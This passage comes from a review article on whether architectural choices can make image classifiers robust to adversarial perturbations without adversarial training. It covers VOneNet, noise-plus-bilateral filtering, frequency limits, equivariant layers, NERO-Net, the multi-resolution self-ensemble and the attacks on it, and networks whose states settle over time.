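|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
| VOneNet | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |
| VOneNet without noise | 74.3 | 20.5 | 41.5 |

The VOneNet was nearly as accurate as the adversarially trained network under attack and much more accurate on clean images. But the comparison favours the VOneNet, because the other network had been trained to resist perturbations at least four times larger than the ℓ∞ ones in the test, and that training lowered its clean accuracy. When Dapello and colleagues allowed large enough perturbations, the VOneNet's accuracy fell to 0%.

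Most of the robustness depends on the noise. The VOneNet gains 34.7 points over the standard network, but only 4.1 without noise. The filters contribute when noise is present, since adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of the VOneNet's improvement on attacks and corruptions combined. The VOneNet also kept more than half of its gain under attack with the noise switched off after training, so the noise must have led the later layers to learn more robust features.

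Other experiments in the same paper count against the argument about ignored features. Drawing the filter settings from uniform distributions instead of biological ones made no measurable difference under attack. Removing the filters for the finest patterns lowered accuracy under attack by 3.8 points, though it should have helped if fine detail were the weakness.

A stronger test is still missing, since AutoAttack didn't run properly on the VOne models that Hoak and colleagues tried.

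### Noise followed by smoothing

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, CVPR 2026) uses noise more directly. During both training and prediction, its preprocessor adds Gaussian noise to every pixel value and then applies a bilateral filter several times.

A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, but gives little weight to neighbours of a very different brightness. If three pixels in a row have values of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.90, an ordinary average sets the middle one to 0.64 and blurs the edge. A bilateral filter gives the 0.90 almost no weight and sets the middle pixel to about 0.51. It therefore smooths away faint patterns and keeps outlines.

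Stalder and colleagues argue that noise and filtering stop different attacks. Around each image is a region of slightly altered images that the network misclassifies. If this region is a thin filament, random noise will probably knock an attacked image out of it, but noise helps little against a large, compact region. An ideal filter pulls an attacked image back towards the original, which works unless the misclassified region comes very close to the original. Combining the two methods should therefore stop more attacks than using either alone.

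The proofs assume a filter that leaves natural images unchanged, but the real filter alters them enough that adding it alone lowered clean accuracy from 74.5% to 69.0%. The analysis also holds the volume of the misclassified region fixed when comparing defences, whereas a network trained with the preprocessor can learn different decision boundaries.

Only one of the team's two sets of CIFAR-10 results is relevant to whether architecture can replace adversarial training. The networks in the next table are all EfficientNet-B0 and had no adversarial training. The perturbation budget is 0.03, just under 8/255, and the attack in the last column uses expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over the noise.

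| Preprocessing | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | ℓ∞ attack (%) | ℓ∞ attack with EOT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Noise | 68.5 | 22.8 | 25.5 | 12.0 |
| Noise, then bilateral filter | 67.9 | 33.9 | 36.5 | 18.9 |

Under EOT, the combination gains 18.7 points, more than the 12.8 points that the separate gains add up to. But the plain ℓ∞ attack is much stronger than FGSM against the undefended network and weaker than FGSM against the defended one, which is a typical sign of masked gradients. EOT removes about half of the apparent robustness. It accounts for the noise but not for any masking by the filter, so 18.9% may still be too high.

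Every network that the team tested with AutoAttack also had adversarial training. The largest, a WideResNet-82-12, reached 74.32% accuracy with the preprocessor, compared with 71.41% for a published network of the same architecture without it. Adding EOT to AutoAttack lowered the 74.32% to 73.00%. For a much smaller WideResNet-28-4, the preprocessor raised accuracy from 58.28% to 67.24%, but EOT cut that to 62.36%, removing more than half of the gain.

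Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack that computes its perturbations through the filter but omits the noise. The preprocessor still helped against this attack, but its unusually large advantage at bigger budgets disappeared. They suspect that masking by the filter had caused that advantage. The preprocessor looks like a useful addition to adversarial training, but alone it leaves a network far below the 44.04% that Madry and colleagues reached.

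### Limiting filters to low frequencies

Fine detail in an image corresponds to high spatial frequencies, where brightness rises and falls over a few pixels. *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization* (Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2023) reports that adversarial training shifts a network's early filters towards low frequencies, and describes an attempt to produce the same shift without training on adversarial examples.

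One approach is to write each filter as a weighted sum of the wave patterns that JPEG compression uses. A 3 × 3 filter has nine patterns, from a constant one, which averages the pixels, to a fine checkerboard. The training loss then penalizes the weights of the high-frequency patterns in the early layers.

The penalty is soft, so the filters can still contain high frequencies, and later layers can amplify whatever gets through. Lukasik and colleagues chose a penalty because a hard limit would delete information the network might need. They also note that adversarial perturbations don't always have high frequencies, and that this varies between datasets.

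Frequency low-cut (FLC) pooling puts a hard limit on the features a network can use by changing how it shrinks its internal images. Keeping every second value of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 gives 1, 1, so a fine pattern turns into a false flat area. FLC pooling removes the frequencies that cause this effect, called aliasing, before shrinking. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) refines the method to remove further artefacts and reports more robustness to both attacks and common corruptions.

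In *First Line of Defense*, Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025) change only the network's first layer. In a ResNet-20, they enlarge that layer's filters from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, increase their number from 16 to 256, and add a max-pooling step, which replaces each value with the largest in the surrounding 5 × 5 window. The large filters are meant to cancel adversarial noise by averaging over many pixels.

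Their comparison covers all of these methods except the refined pooling. It uses a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of only 1/255. The entries are accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Clean | FGSM | 40-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 91.26 | 42.86 | 27.03 | 12.41 |
| FLC pooling | 91.52 | 52.49 | 30.25 | 8.48 |
| Filter-frequency penalty | 90.54 | 53.12 | 44.42 | 29.14 |
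| Redesigned first layer | 83.09 | 59.56 | 59.98 | 55.14 |
| One-step adversarial training | 70.31 | 49.93 | 46.34 | 36.47 |

FLC pooling, the only hard frequency limit in this section, does better than the standard network under FGSM and PGD but worse under AutoAttack. The soft penalty raises robust accuracy by 17 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

The redesigned first layer has the best robust accuracy, but it restricts very little. A 15 × 15 filter with zeros everywhere outside its centre is a 3 × 3 filter, so the new layer can represent every filter the old one could. Only the max-pooling discards information. If the filters smooth the image, they learned to do so in training, and they might not with other data. Suresh and colleagues say that the layer alone doesn't make ImageNet networks robust. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the layer raised AutoAttack accuracy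 from 24.08% to 28.08% and lowered clean accuracy from 69.7% to 60.98%.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that their design beats adversarial training, but the adversarially trained network in the table is a very weak example. Lukasik's team trained it with one-step FGSM at 8/255, and it scores 36.47% against perturbations of 1/255. Madry and colleagues' 2018 network scores 44.04% against perturbations eight times larger. Lukasik and colleagues say that the robustness they expect from ordinary training can't be compared with that of methods that optimise for robustness directly.

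The small perturbation budget of 1/255 also makes every method look better. Even an undefended VGG16, an older convolutional network, has 43.83% accuracy under AutoAttack at this budget. The redesigned first layer reaches at most 62.27%, with an EfficientNet-B0. BRONet, the Lipschitz network of Lai and colleagues, has 68.8% accuracy at twice the budget, although it is a much larger network.

### Symmetry and class-specific features

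Some designs leave fine detail alone and restrict how features relate to one another. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, use equivariant layers, whose output changes predictably when the image is rotated or resized. Formally, a layer f is equivariant if

f(g · x) = ρ(g) f(x)

for every transformation g in some set, where ρ(g) is the matching change in the output. For rotations by multiples of 90°, the layer applies each filter in all four orientations. Turning the image then turns the resulting feature maps and changes their order, but creates no new values. This is a hard constraint, because it holds for any filter weights.

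Wang and colleagues prove that such a network is equally sensitive to small changes in an image and in its rotated copies, but this result doesn't limit how sensitive it is. If a pattern δ fools the network on an image x, the symmetry ensures that the rotated pattern fools it on the rotated image.

They also prove that the gradient varies little when a perturbation moves the image along its orbit, the set of all its transformed copies. They acknowledge in the proof that symmetry doesn't limit the effect of other perturbations. With only four rotations, the orbit consists of four separate points, so no small perturbation can move the image along it. Symmetry therefore doesn't limit the effect of any small adversarial perturbation in this case.

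The measured results are much better than one would expect from the theory. The next table compares the CIFAR-10 results of a ten-layer, fully equivariant network trained without adversarial training and an ordinary network trained with it.

| ℓ∞ budget | Equivariant, FGSM (%) | Equivariant, PGD (%) | Adversarially trained, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73.01 | 64.96 | 67.0 |
| 0.03 (about 8/255) | 67.09 | 52.37 | 54.0 |
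| 0.05 | 60.23 | 37.80 | 42.1 |

If the 52.37% accuracy held up under stronger attacks, it would be the best evidence so far that architecture can replace adversarial training. It is well above BRONet's 21.0% and even exceeds the 44.04% of Madry and colleagues' network under AutoAttack. Accuracy also falls steadily as the budget grows, to 12.46% at 0.10, which is a good sign.

There are strong reasons to doubt this robustness, though. Wang and colleagues tested only FGSM and PGD, and many defences that withstood these attacks were later broken by others. Their partly equivariant networks were also far less robust. On CIFAR-100, the best of these kept 29.62% accuracy under PGD with a perturbation size of 0.01, and 6.04% at 0.04. An independent AutoAttack evaluation of the fully equivariant network would take little compute and help show whether its robustness is real.

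Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, try to give each class its own features. They divide the network's final feature vector h into equal blocks, one per class. With 512 features and 100 classes, each class gets five, and twelve are left over. For an image of class y, the training loss includes the penalty

(1/|O|) Σ hⱼ² over all j in O,

where O contains every feature outside the block for y. A photograph of a dog should then activate only the dog features, so that an attacker would have to create a strong signal in another class's block. As a term in the loss, CCAR is a soft penalty.

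Samanta and colleagues derive a certified radius for changes in the features, not the pixels. If the radius is 1 and the earlier layers can stretch distances by a factor of 100, a change of length 0.01 to the image could be enough to reach that radius. Without a bound on the stretching, the certificate gives no guarantee against adversarial images.

The experimental results are consistent with this gap. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, CCAR improved accuracy under random noise and under FGSM at budgets up to 8/255. Under 20-step PGD it did about as well as the undefended network, and Samanta and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't resist iterative attacks. CCAR handles wrong training labels much better. With 90% label noise on CIFAR-100, its learned features gave 74.21% accuracy, compared with 52.74% for standard training.

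### NERO-Net and the choice of attack

Researchers can search for architectures that happen to be robust instead of designing a restriction by hand. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) did this with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm started from NSGA-Net, an architecture from earlier work. It repeatedly made four altered copies of the best network so far, trained them on clean CIFAR-10 images for 10 to 30 minutes each, and kept the best. Each of the five runs lasted 100 generations and evaluated 400 candidates.

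The score combined clean accuracy with accuracy under FGSM at 8/255. Valentim and colleagues chose this weak attack because they expected a stronger one to reduce nearly every candidate's accuracy to about zero, leaving the algorithm nothing to select for.

The winning network scored 47.88% under FGSM after longer standard training, and 40.40% under AutoAttack after adversarial training. Both the training and the attack differ between these two results, so the higher first score doesn't show that the architecture alone gives more robustness than adversarial training does. The full results show what each difference contributes.

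| Attack at 8/255 | NSGA-Net, standard (%) | NERO-Net, standard (%) | NSGA-Net, adversarial (%) | NERO-Net, adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.55 | 93.47 | 84.89 | 84.08 |
| FGSM | 39.73 | 47.88 | 64.93 | 60.09 |
| 20-step PGD | 0.00 | 0.13 | 50.75 | 44.69 |
| AutoAttack | not reported | not reported | 47.13 | 40.40 |

With standard training, NERO-Net's accuracy is 47.88% under FGSM but 0.13% under PGD. Valentim and colleagues report no AutoAttack score for this version, but it would almost certainly be close to zero, because AutoAttack is generally stronger than 20-step PGD. Adversarial training raises accuracy to 60.09% under FGSM and 44.69% under PGD.

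The figures under attack also count only images that the network classified correctly beforehand. As a share of all test images, which is how RobustBench counts, 40.40% becomes

0.8408 × 0.4040 ≈ 34%.

Valentim and colleagues say that calling the evolved network robust would be misleading. After adversarial training, it did worse under ℓ∞ attacks than the NSGA-Net it evolved from, whose overall AutoAttack accuracy is about 40%. They suggest that a network with eight times as many parameters may need to be trained differently. Under ℓ2 attacks, the evolved network did better, with 70.98% accuracy on a shortened AutoAttack compared with 60.79% for NSGA-Net.

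The evolutionary search selected architectures for resistance to one-step attacks, so it found one that resists them well. It improved the score against FGSM, a one-step attack, by eight points, but the score against PGD, which takes many steps, by only about a tenth of a point.

### Shallow networks for intrusion detection

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, report an architecture that beats adversarial training outright, though not on images. Their networks label computer traffic as harmless or as one of several kinds of attack, using up to 123 features of each connection. Across about 2,200 configurations, networks were harder to fool when they had fewer layers, used ReLU, and received fewer features, down to about 30.

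The recommended network has one hidden layer and uses 30 features. Attacks with a budget of 0.5 (half a standard deviation for the numerical features) flipped fewer than 30% of its correct answers. They flipped more than 50% for adversarially trained ReLU networks that had four or five hidden layers and used all 123 features. The small network also classified unmodified traffic almost perfectly.

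Using fewer features probably accounts for part of this advantage. The budget applies to each feature separately, so an attacker can combine about four times as many small changes with 123 features as with 30. But the comparison changes the depth, the number of features and the training all at once. Adversarially training a network with one hidden layer and the same 30 features would show whether the simple design replaces adversarial training or is only a better starting point for it.

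The attacks were FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random start. All three follow the gradient of the loss, and elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, because a unit with a negative input passes no gradient back. They treat this as a strength, but it is a reason to distrust the result against an attacker who knows the defence. Such an attacker could use a gradient-free search, or replace ReLU with a smooth function when computing the gradient, and the study includes neither attack.

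It also leaves realistic attacks to future work. Features of real traffic constrain one another, so an intruder can't set each one independently. That could make the networks safer in practice than the tests suggest. But an intruder can also make large changes to the few features that are easy to control, and tests that allow only small changes to each feature don't cover such attacks.

### The strongest attack each design has faced

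None of these teams reports an AutoAttack score at 8/255 for a network without adversarial training. Three designs were tested with AutoAttack, but only at 1/255, and the highest score in the table at about 8/255 was measured with plain PGD. The table includes only results without adversarial training and is ordered by type of attack, from strongest to weakest. Accuracy is a percentage of all test images unless stated otherwise.

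| Design | Data and ℓ∞ budget | Strongest attack reported | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned first layer, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | AutoAttack | 83.1 | 55.1 |
| Filter-frequency penalty, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | AutoAttack | 90.5 | 29.1 |
| FLC pooling, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | AutoAttack | 91.5 | 8.5 |
| Noise and bilateral filter, EfficientNet-B0 | CIFAR-10, about 8/255 | ℓ∞ attack with EOT | 67.9 | 18.9 |
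| VOneNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, up to 1/255 | PGD with EOT | 71.7 | 51.1 (average over three norms) |
| Fully equivariant network, ten layers | CIFAR-10, about 8/255 | PGD | not reported | 52.4 |
| NERO-Net | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20-step PGD | 93.5 | 0.1 |
| CCAR | ImageNet-100, up to 8/255 | 20-step PGD | 80.6 | about the same as undefended |
| Shallow intrusion detector | Network traffic, 0.5 | PGD | over 99 | over 70 (share of correct answers kept, average over attacks) |

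## The multi-resolution self-ensemble: claim, attack and correction

One defence has an AutoAttack score at the full CIFAR-10 budget without adversarial training. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of 72% in August 2024, less than two points below the network that leads RobustBench. An adaptive attack has since reduced the robust accuracy of a version of the defence to about 11%, although the first report of that attack contained a serious error.

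### How the defence works

Fort and Lakshminarayanan took their inspiration from the human eye. It moves constantly and sees sharply only at the centre of its view, so the brain receives many slightly different versions of a scene. An ordinary classifier receives one fixed image. The defence gives a network several versions at once:

1. Make copies of the 32 × 32 image at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and enlarge each copy back to full size.
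2. Add random noise to every copy, shift it by up to three pixels, and slightly alter its contrast and colour.
3. Stack the four copies into a single input with 12 channels, and train a network to classify the stack.
4. Freeze the network and train a small linear classifier on the output of each layer.
5. Combine the predictions of these classifiers using a voting rule called CrossMax.

The main version starts from a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet classification. It gets a new first layer, to accept the 12 channels, and a new last layer, and then goes through a few epochs of ordinary training on clean CIFAR images. All the voters come from one network, hence the name "self-ensemble".

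The fourth step relies on the observation that an attack on one layer mostly leaves distant layers unharmed. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan perturbed images to change a network's final answer, classifiers attached to all but the last few layers still mostly gave the right one. Attacks on early layers also left the late layers mostly unharmed, and vice versa. To fool a vote among the layers, an attacker would need one perturbation that misleads many of them together. These attacks don't show how hard it is to find one, because each was aimed at a single layer.

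### CrossMax on a small table of scores

The obvious way to combine several predictions is to average their scores, but then one badly fooled predictor can decide the result. Suppose three layers score a picture of a dog, and an attacker has fooled the last of them:

| Predictor | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Middle layer | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Last layer, fooled | 2 | 1 | 14 |
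| Average | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.0 |

The average favours "car", although two of the three layers favour "dog". CrossMax first subtracts each row's highest score from every score in that row, so that no predictor can dominate because its scores are large. It then does the same for each column and takes the middle value of each column.

| Predictor | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer, after the row step | 0 | −2 | −4 |
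| Middle layer, after the row step | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Last layer, after the row step | −12 | −13 | 0 |
| Early layer, after the column step | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Middle layer, after the column step | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Last layer, after the column step | −12 | −12 | 0 |
| Middle value | 0 | −1 | −4 |

"Dog" now wins, and raising the fooled layer's score for "car" from 14 to 1,000 wouldn't change that. When combining layers of one network, Fort and Lakshminarayanan take the third-highest value in each column instead of the middle one, because early layers are less accurate. The exact choice seems to matter little. In an independent re-implementation, *self ensembling resnet152*, using the second-highest value instead of the third changed the results by only 1% or 2%.

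Because of the column step, a class's final score is its median value across the predictors minus its highest value. CrossMax therefore picks the class for which the predictors' scores agree most closely, whether those scores are high or low. If every predictor gave identical scores, all the classes would tie at zero. The defence still has a clean accuracy of 87%, presumably because the layers' scores differ more for the wrong classes than for the right one.

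The rule also makes gradient attacks harder. Each class's final score depends on only two predictors, the one with the best value and the one in the chosen position, and which predictors these are can change as the image changes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, because the attacker then has to fool a changing set of predictors. The scores change continuously, unlike those in a k-WTA network, but their slopes change abruptly, and the gradient at any given image leaves out most of the layers. This could be enough to mask the gradient.

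### The claimed results

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack for networks with random components, at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The next table gives accuracies, in per cent, for their ResNet-152 without adversarial training and for the adversarially trained networks that led RobustBench.

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
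|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution input only | 89.2 | 41.4 | 65.7 | 25.0 |
| One self-ensemble | 87.1 | 53.1 | 65.7 | 46.3 |
| Three self-ensembles combined | 90.2 | 71.9 | 67.7 | 48.2 |
| RobustBench leader | 93.7 | 73.7 | – | 42.7 |

The headline figures of 72% and 48% come from using CrossMax again to combine three separately trained self-ensembles. A single self-ensemble scores 53% on CIFAR-10. ImageNet pretraining isn't essential, since a smaller ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached 64%, with a clean accuracy of 77%.

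The CIFAR-10 figures for ResNet-152 come from 128 test images, so the 72% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. It is also not entirely clear what the headline figures measure. AutoAttack's own tally after its last attack was lower, at 68.8% on CIFAR-10 and 37.3% on CIFAR-100. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe robust accuracy as the score when the attacked images go back into the network. This second pass draws new noise, which may undo some of the attacks and probably explains the difference. On CIFAR-100, the defence beats the best adversarially trained network by five points on the headline figure but trails it by five on AutoAttack's tally.

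Robustness also depended heavily on the training settings. Only a small learning rate produced much robustness, and robust accuracy peaked early in training and then declined. Networks with similarly high clean accuracy could be robust or fragile. The noise, the stack of copies and the voting rule are architectural because they apply whatever weights the network has, but they don't limit how steeply the scores can change.

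Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked for gradient masking by removing parts of CrossMax from a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble that also had light adversarial training. Accuracy under attack fell from 57.8% to 39.1% when they replaced the last step with an ordinary average, and was 48.4% when they also removed the column step. They argued that accuracy would have collapsed if CrossMax had been masking the gradient. But every variant kept its random noise and shifts, so the check couldn't detect masking from those sources. They also attacked each variant directly, when it would have been more informative to build the attack on a simplified model and then run it against the full defence.

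Fort and Lakshminarayanan also argued from how the attacks looked. Large adversarial perturbations of an ordinary classifier's input usually look like noise. When they pushed a photograph of a pear towards "apple" on their multi-resolution network, the attack added an edge down the middle and turned the pear into two apples. An elephant pushed towards "dinosaur" became green and spiky. The same procedure also produced recognisable pictures when it started from a plain grey image. From these results they proposed the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which holds that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically make sense to people.

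### The first evaluation and its error

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence was not robust. The team included Carlini and Tramèr, who had helped break most of the defences in the 2018 and 2020 surveys. They trained models with Fort's released code, and their adaptive attack cut the models' accuracy to 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, apparently within the standard budget.

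Fort tried to reproduce the attack and got inconsistent results. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that the team's code allowed much larger perturbations than intended. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, and within each round the code kept every pixel within 8/255 of its value at the start of that round. But each new round started from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the changes could add up to more than 8/255.

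Fort measured a total change of 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds could reach 160/255. By the sixteenth round, the attacker could in principle have turned any photograph into uniform grey, so the 4% and 1% figures don't measure robustness at 8/255.

Jie Zhang, the report's first author, confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later. Comparing each finished image with its original would have revealed the mistake immediately.

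### The corrected evaluation

In February 2025, Zhang and colleagues published new results with the budget properly enforced. The defence kept 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. The correction raised both figures but did not change the main conclusion.

On CIFAR-10, the team's model had 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 10.9% under the strongest adaptive attack. More than four fifths of the images that withstood AutoAttack therefore had an adversarial example within the budget. The team traced the gap to gradient masking, caused by the defence's randomness and how it combined predictions. They overcame the masking with familiar techniques, including averaging gradients over random draws and transferring attacks from one model to another.

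Fort and Lakshminarayanan had already used a version of AutoAttack adapted to random networks, so randomness alone probably doesn't account for the whole 51-point drop.

A smaller experiment in Keller Jordan's *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble* shows CrossMax's contribution more clearly. Jordan trained ten separate networks, with no multi-resolution input and no classifiers on intermediate layers, and combined them into two ensembles, one using CrossMax and the other using the standard method. The table gives each ensemble's percentage accuracy on two sets of attacked images.

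| PGD designed against | CrossMax ensemble | Standard ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| The CrossMax ensemble | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| The standard ensemble | 2.2 | 2.4 |

An attack that follows the gradient through CrossMax barely works on either ensemble. An attack that ignores CrossMax breaks both equally well, so in this experiment the voting rule made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without removing any. The experiment does not measure how much the multi-resolution input contributes. Jordan notes that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported only about 17% for their ten-network ensemble, and suggests that their stronger attack partly overcame the masking.

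Zhang and colleagues' corrected figures come from only 100 images, so the 95% range is roughly 6% to 19% on CIFAR-10 and 9% to 22% on CIFAR-100. The team also tested models built from a public demonstration, which were weaker than the best version in the original paper. Sampling error still can't plausibly explain the gap between 11% and 72%. The 11% is also below the 21.0% that BRONet kept on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, although BRONet has faced only AutoAttack there. An ordinary network keeps about 0%, so the defence may provide a little real robustness.

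### Fort's reply

Fort accepts that the defence is somewhat vulnerable to properly limited adaptive attacks, but argues that its remaining robustness is substantial. In January 2025, before the corrected results came out, Fort ran an adaptive attack within the 8/255 limit on a stronger self-ensemble, which used all 54 layers of the ResNet-152. The ensemble kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a figure Fort calls preliminary.

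Fort's result is compatible with the team's 14%, given the different models and the small sample. If the true value is only slightly above 20%, it is also less than half of the 48% originally claimed. The test supports the finding that AutoAttack had greatly overstated the defence's robustness, but it also suggests that the stronger version holds up somewhat better than the demonstration. Because Fort developed the defence, the test is weaker evidence than an independent evaluation would be.

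Fort's more interesting objection is that some successful attacks on the self-ensemble may not deserve to count, because the perturbations, though within the size limit, seemed to change what people saw too. At a lecture at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes to choose from. The network now classified a picture of a house as a road and a picture of the sea as a mountain, and the audience overwhelmingly chose the same classes as the network. Fort concludes that benchmarks wrongly assume that a change of 8/255 never alters the right answer.

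The demonstration is some evidence that such images exist, but it can't show how common they are. Fort picked the two images, and he could have found two even if people read nearly all the others correctly. The short list of answers also makes agreement easier, as Dujmović and colleagues found. A tiny, blurred sea may look more like a mountain than any other option, even to someone who would never have thought of a mountain unprompted. Fort also doesn't report in his note how the audience classified the unaltered pictures.

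If changes in human perception explained the whole fall in accuracy from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, people would misread about a third of all the test images after the attack. In the larger human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people could not recognise 7% of the CIFAR-10 test images after an attack on a different network. Attacks on a self-ensemble might mislead people more often. Researchers could test this by showing people a random sample of the successful attacks, mixed with the original photographs and with versions in which the same perturbations are turned upside down, and letting them choose among all 100 classes.

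The demonstration is also hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which Fort and Lakshminarayanan wrote that their results should make readers doubt that people can fall for adversarial examples. The lecture audience apparently changed its answers because of perturbations within the standard budget. One way to reconcile the two is to say that these perturbations changed what the pictures show, so neither the audience nor the network was mistaken.

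Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented the defence at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2024. Fort's ML Anthology page, which includes papers from as late as 2026, lists only the workshop version of the paper. No independent test of the 54-layer model seems to have appeared, so its robustness remains uncertain.

### Why interpretable gradients don't prove robustness

The Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis is the converse of an established observation. Adversarially trained networks tend to have gradients that people can interpret, but that doesn't mean every network with such gradients is robust.

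A linear classifier shows why a gradient can become recognisable without the model becoming more robust. In the earlier example, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, the attacker could move the score by 0.96. The gradient is the list of weights, so it looks like noise if their signs are scattered at random. If the same signs are rearranged so that the positive weights form the silhouette of a dog, the gradient becomes a recognisable picture. The attacker can still move the score by exactly 0.96, because that amount depends on the sizes of the weights, which haven't changed.

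In a more realistic example, Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked ordinary, undefended image classifiers. They built each perturbation as a sum of patterns at many resolutions and added random shifts and noise while optimising it. The results were clear pictures of the target classes. They also introduced these techniques one at a time in attacks on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Attacking only the full-resolution image produced a perturbation that looked like noise. Adding random shifts and noise brought out the outlines of buildings, and adding the other resolutions completed the picture.

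So a fragile network can produce interpretable attacks if the optimisation includes several resolutions, shifts and noise. The self-ensemble has all three built into its first steps, and every gradient of the full model passes through them. Its attacks might therefore look meaningful even if the rest of the network isn't robust. The most striking pictures, the pear and the elephant, also came from very large perturbations of up to 128/255, sixteen times the standard budget. Such pictures show one direction in which the network's answer changes, but a much smaller perturbation in a less meaningful direction might also change it.

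Zhang and colleagues compare the self-ensemble with an earlier defence that followed much the same course. *ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proposed deleting random pixels from an image and filling them in by matrix estimation, which reconstructs a table of numbers from a sample of its entries. This works if the table has a simple overall structure, as most CIFAR-10 images do, since a sum of fewer than five basic patterns captures 90% of their energy. Deleting pixels should break up the pattern the attacker added, and the reconstruction should bring back the main shapes. The network trains on ten reconstructed versions of each image and no adversarial examples.

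ME-Net kept 40.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under 1,000 steps of PGD. The attack used BPDA to approximate the gradient of the reconstruction step, which isn't differentiable. Two attacks that Yang and colleagues designed specifically against ME-Net were weaker, leaving it with 41.5% and 64.9% accuracy.

The earlier BPDA attack on ME-Net did not average gradients over the random pixel deletions. Tramèr and colleagues repeated it on a version of ME-Net with a faster reconstruction method, and accuracy fell to 35%. When they averaged every gradient over 40 random sets of deleted pixels, accuracy fell to 15%. The averaged attack reduced the accuracy of a version with the original, slower method to 13%. The adversarially trained ME-Net dropped from 50% to 32%, which is lower than the same network achieves with adversarial training alone.

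Tramèr and colleagues then removed the deletion and reconstruction steps and attacked the bare ResNet-18. Its gradients were highly interpretable, much like those of an adversarially trained network, yet the attack cut its accuracy to 10%. The researchers were surprised that it didn't fall further. Ordinarily trained networks usually keep almost no accuracy under attack, so training on damaged and repaired photographs had apparently made this one slightly robust. The self-ensemble was similar, with interpretable gradients and 11% accuracy. In both cases, the gradients may have been a sign of some robustness, but they didn't show how little there was.

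Tramèr and colleagues do accept interpretability as supporting evidence. In the same survey, they attacked a classifier made of adversarially trained detectors, one for each class, and reduced its measured robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. They believed that this was close to the true figure partly because unlimited attacks on the detectors produced recognisable pictures. However, the pictures had looked just as convincing when the reported accuracy was 55%.

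## Networks whose internal state evolves over time

Some networks let a layer's internal state change over time until it settles. If the layer settles into the same state for two slightly different images, the difference between them doesn't reach the later layers. In September 2026, a team reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network of this type without adversarial training, about three percentage points above the RobustBench leader. Nobody outside the team seems to have tested it, and similar networks have done badly in independent tests.

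### Settling into a stable state

Suppose a layer's state is a single number z, which starts at a value computed from the image and then changes at the rate

dz/dt = 1 − z.

The distance between z and 1 shrinks steadily, and after five units of time less than 1% of it remains. This layer absorbs any disturbance, but it also absorbs the image, because every input ends up near 1. To separate two classes, the layer needs at least two resting states. The equation

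dz/dt = z − z³

has stable ones at 1 and −1. Every positive starting value moves towards 1 and every negative one towards −1. The starting values that lead to the same resting state form its basin, and here the two basins meet at 0.

Inside a basin, the layer shrinks differences between states, as intended. States that start at 0.9 and 1.1 are less than 0.00001 apart after five units of time. But states that start at 0.02 and −0.02 end up near 0.95 and −0.95, which makes the difference between them 47 times larger. Stability around a resting state therefore doesn't guarantee robustness for inputs near the edge of its basin. Whether a change of 8/255 can move an image across that edge depends on where the earlier layers place the image.

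Settling also weakens the gradient. At a starting value of 0.9, a small change in the start changes the final state by only 0.00006 times as much, even though the other basin begins 0.9 away. The gradient's sign still gives the right direction in this example, but in a large network, rounding errors or random variation could obscure it. A layer that settles well can therefore mask its gradients even if nobody designed it to.

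### Neural differential equations

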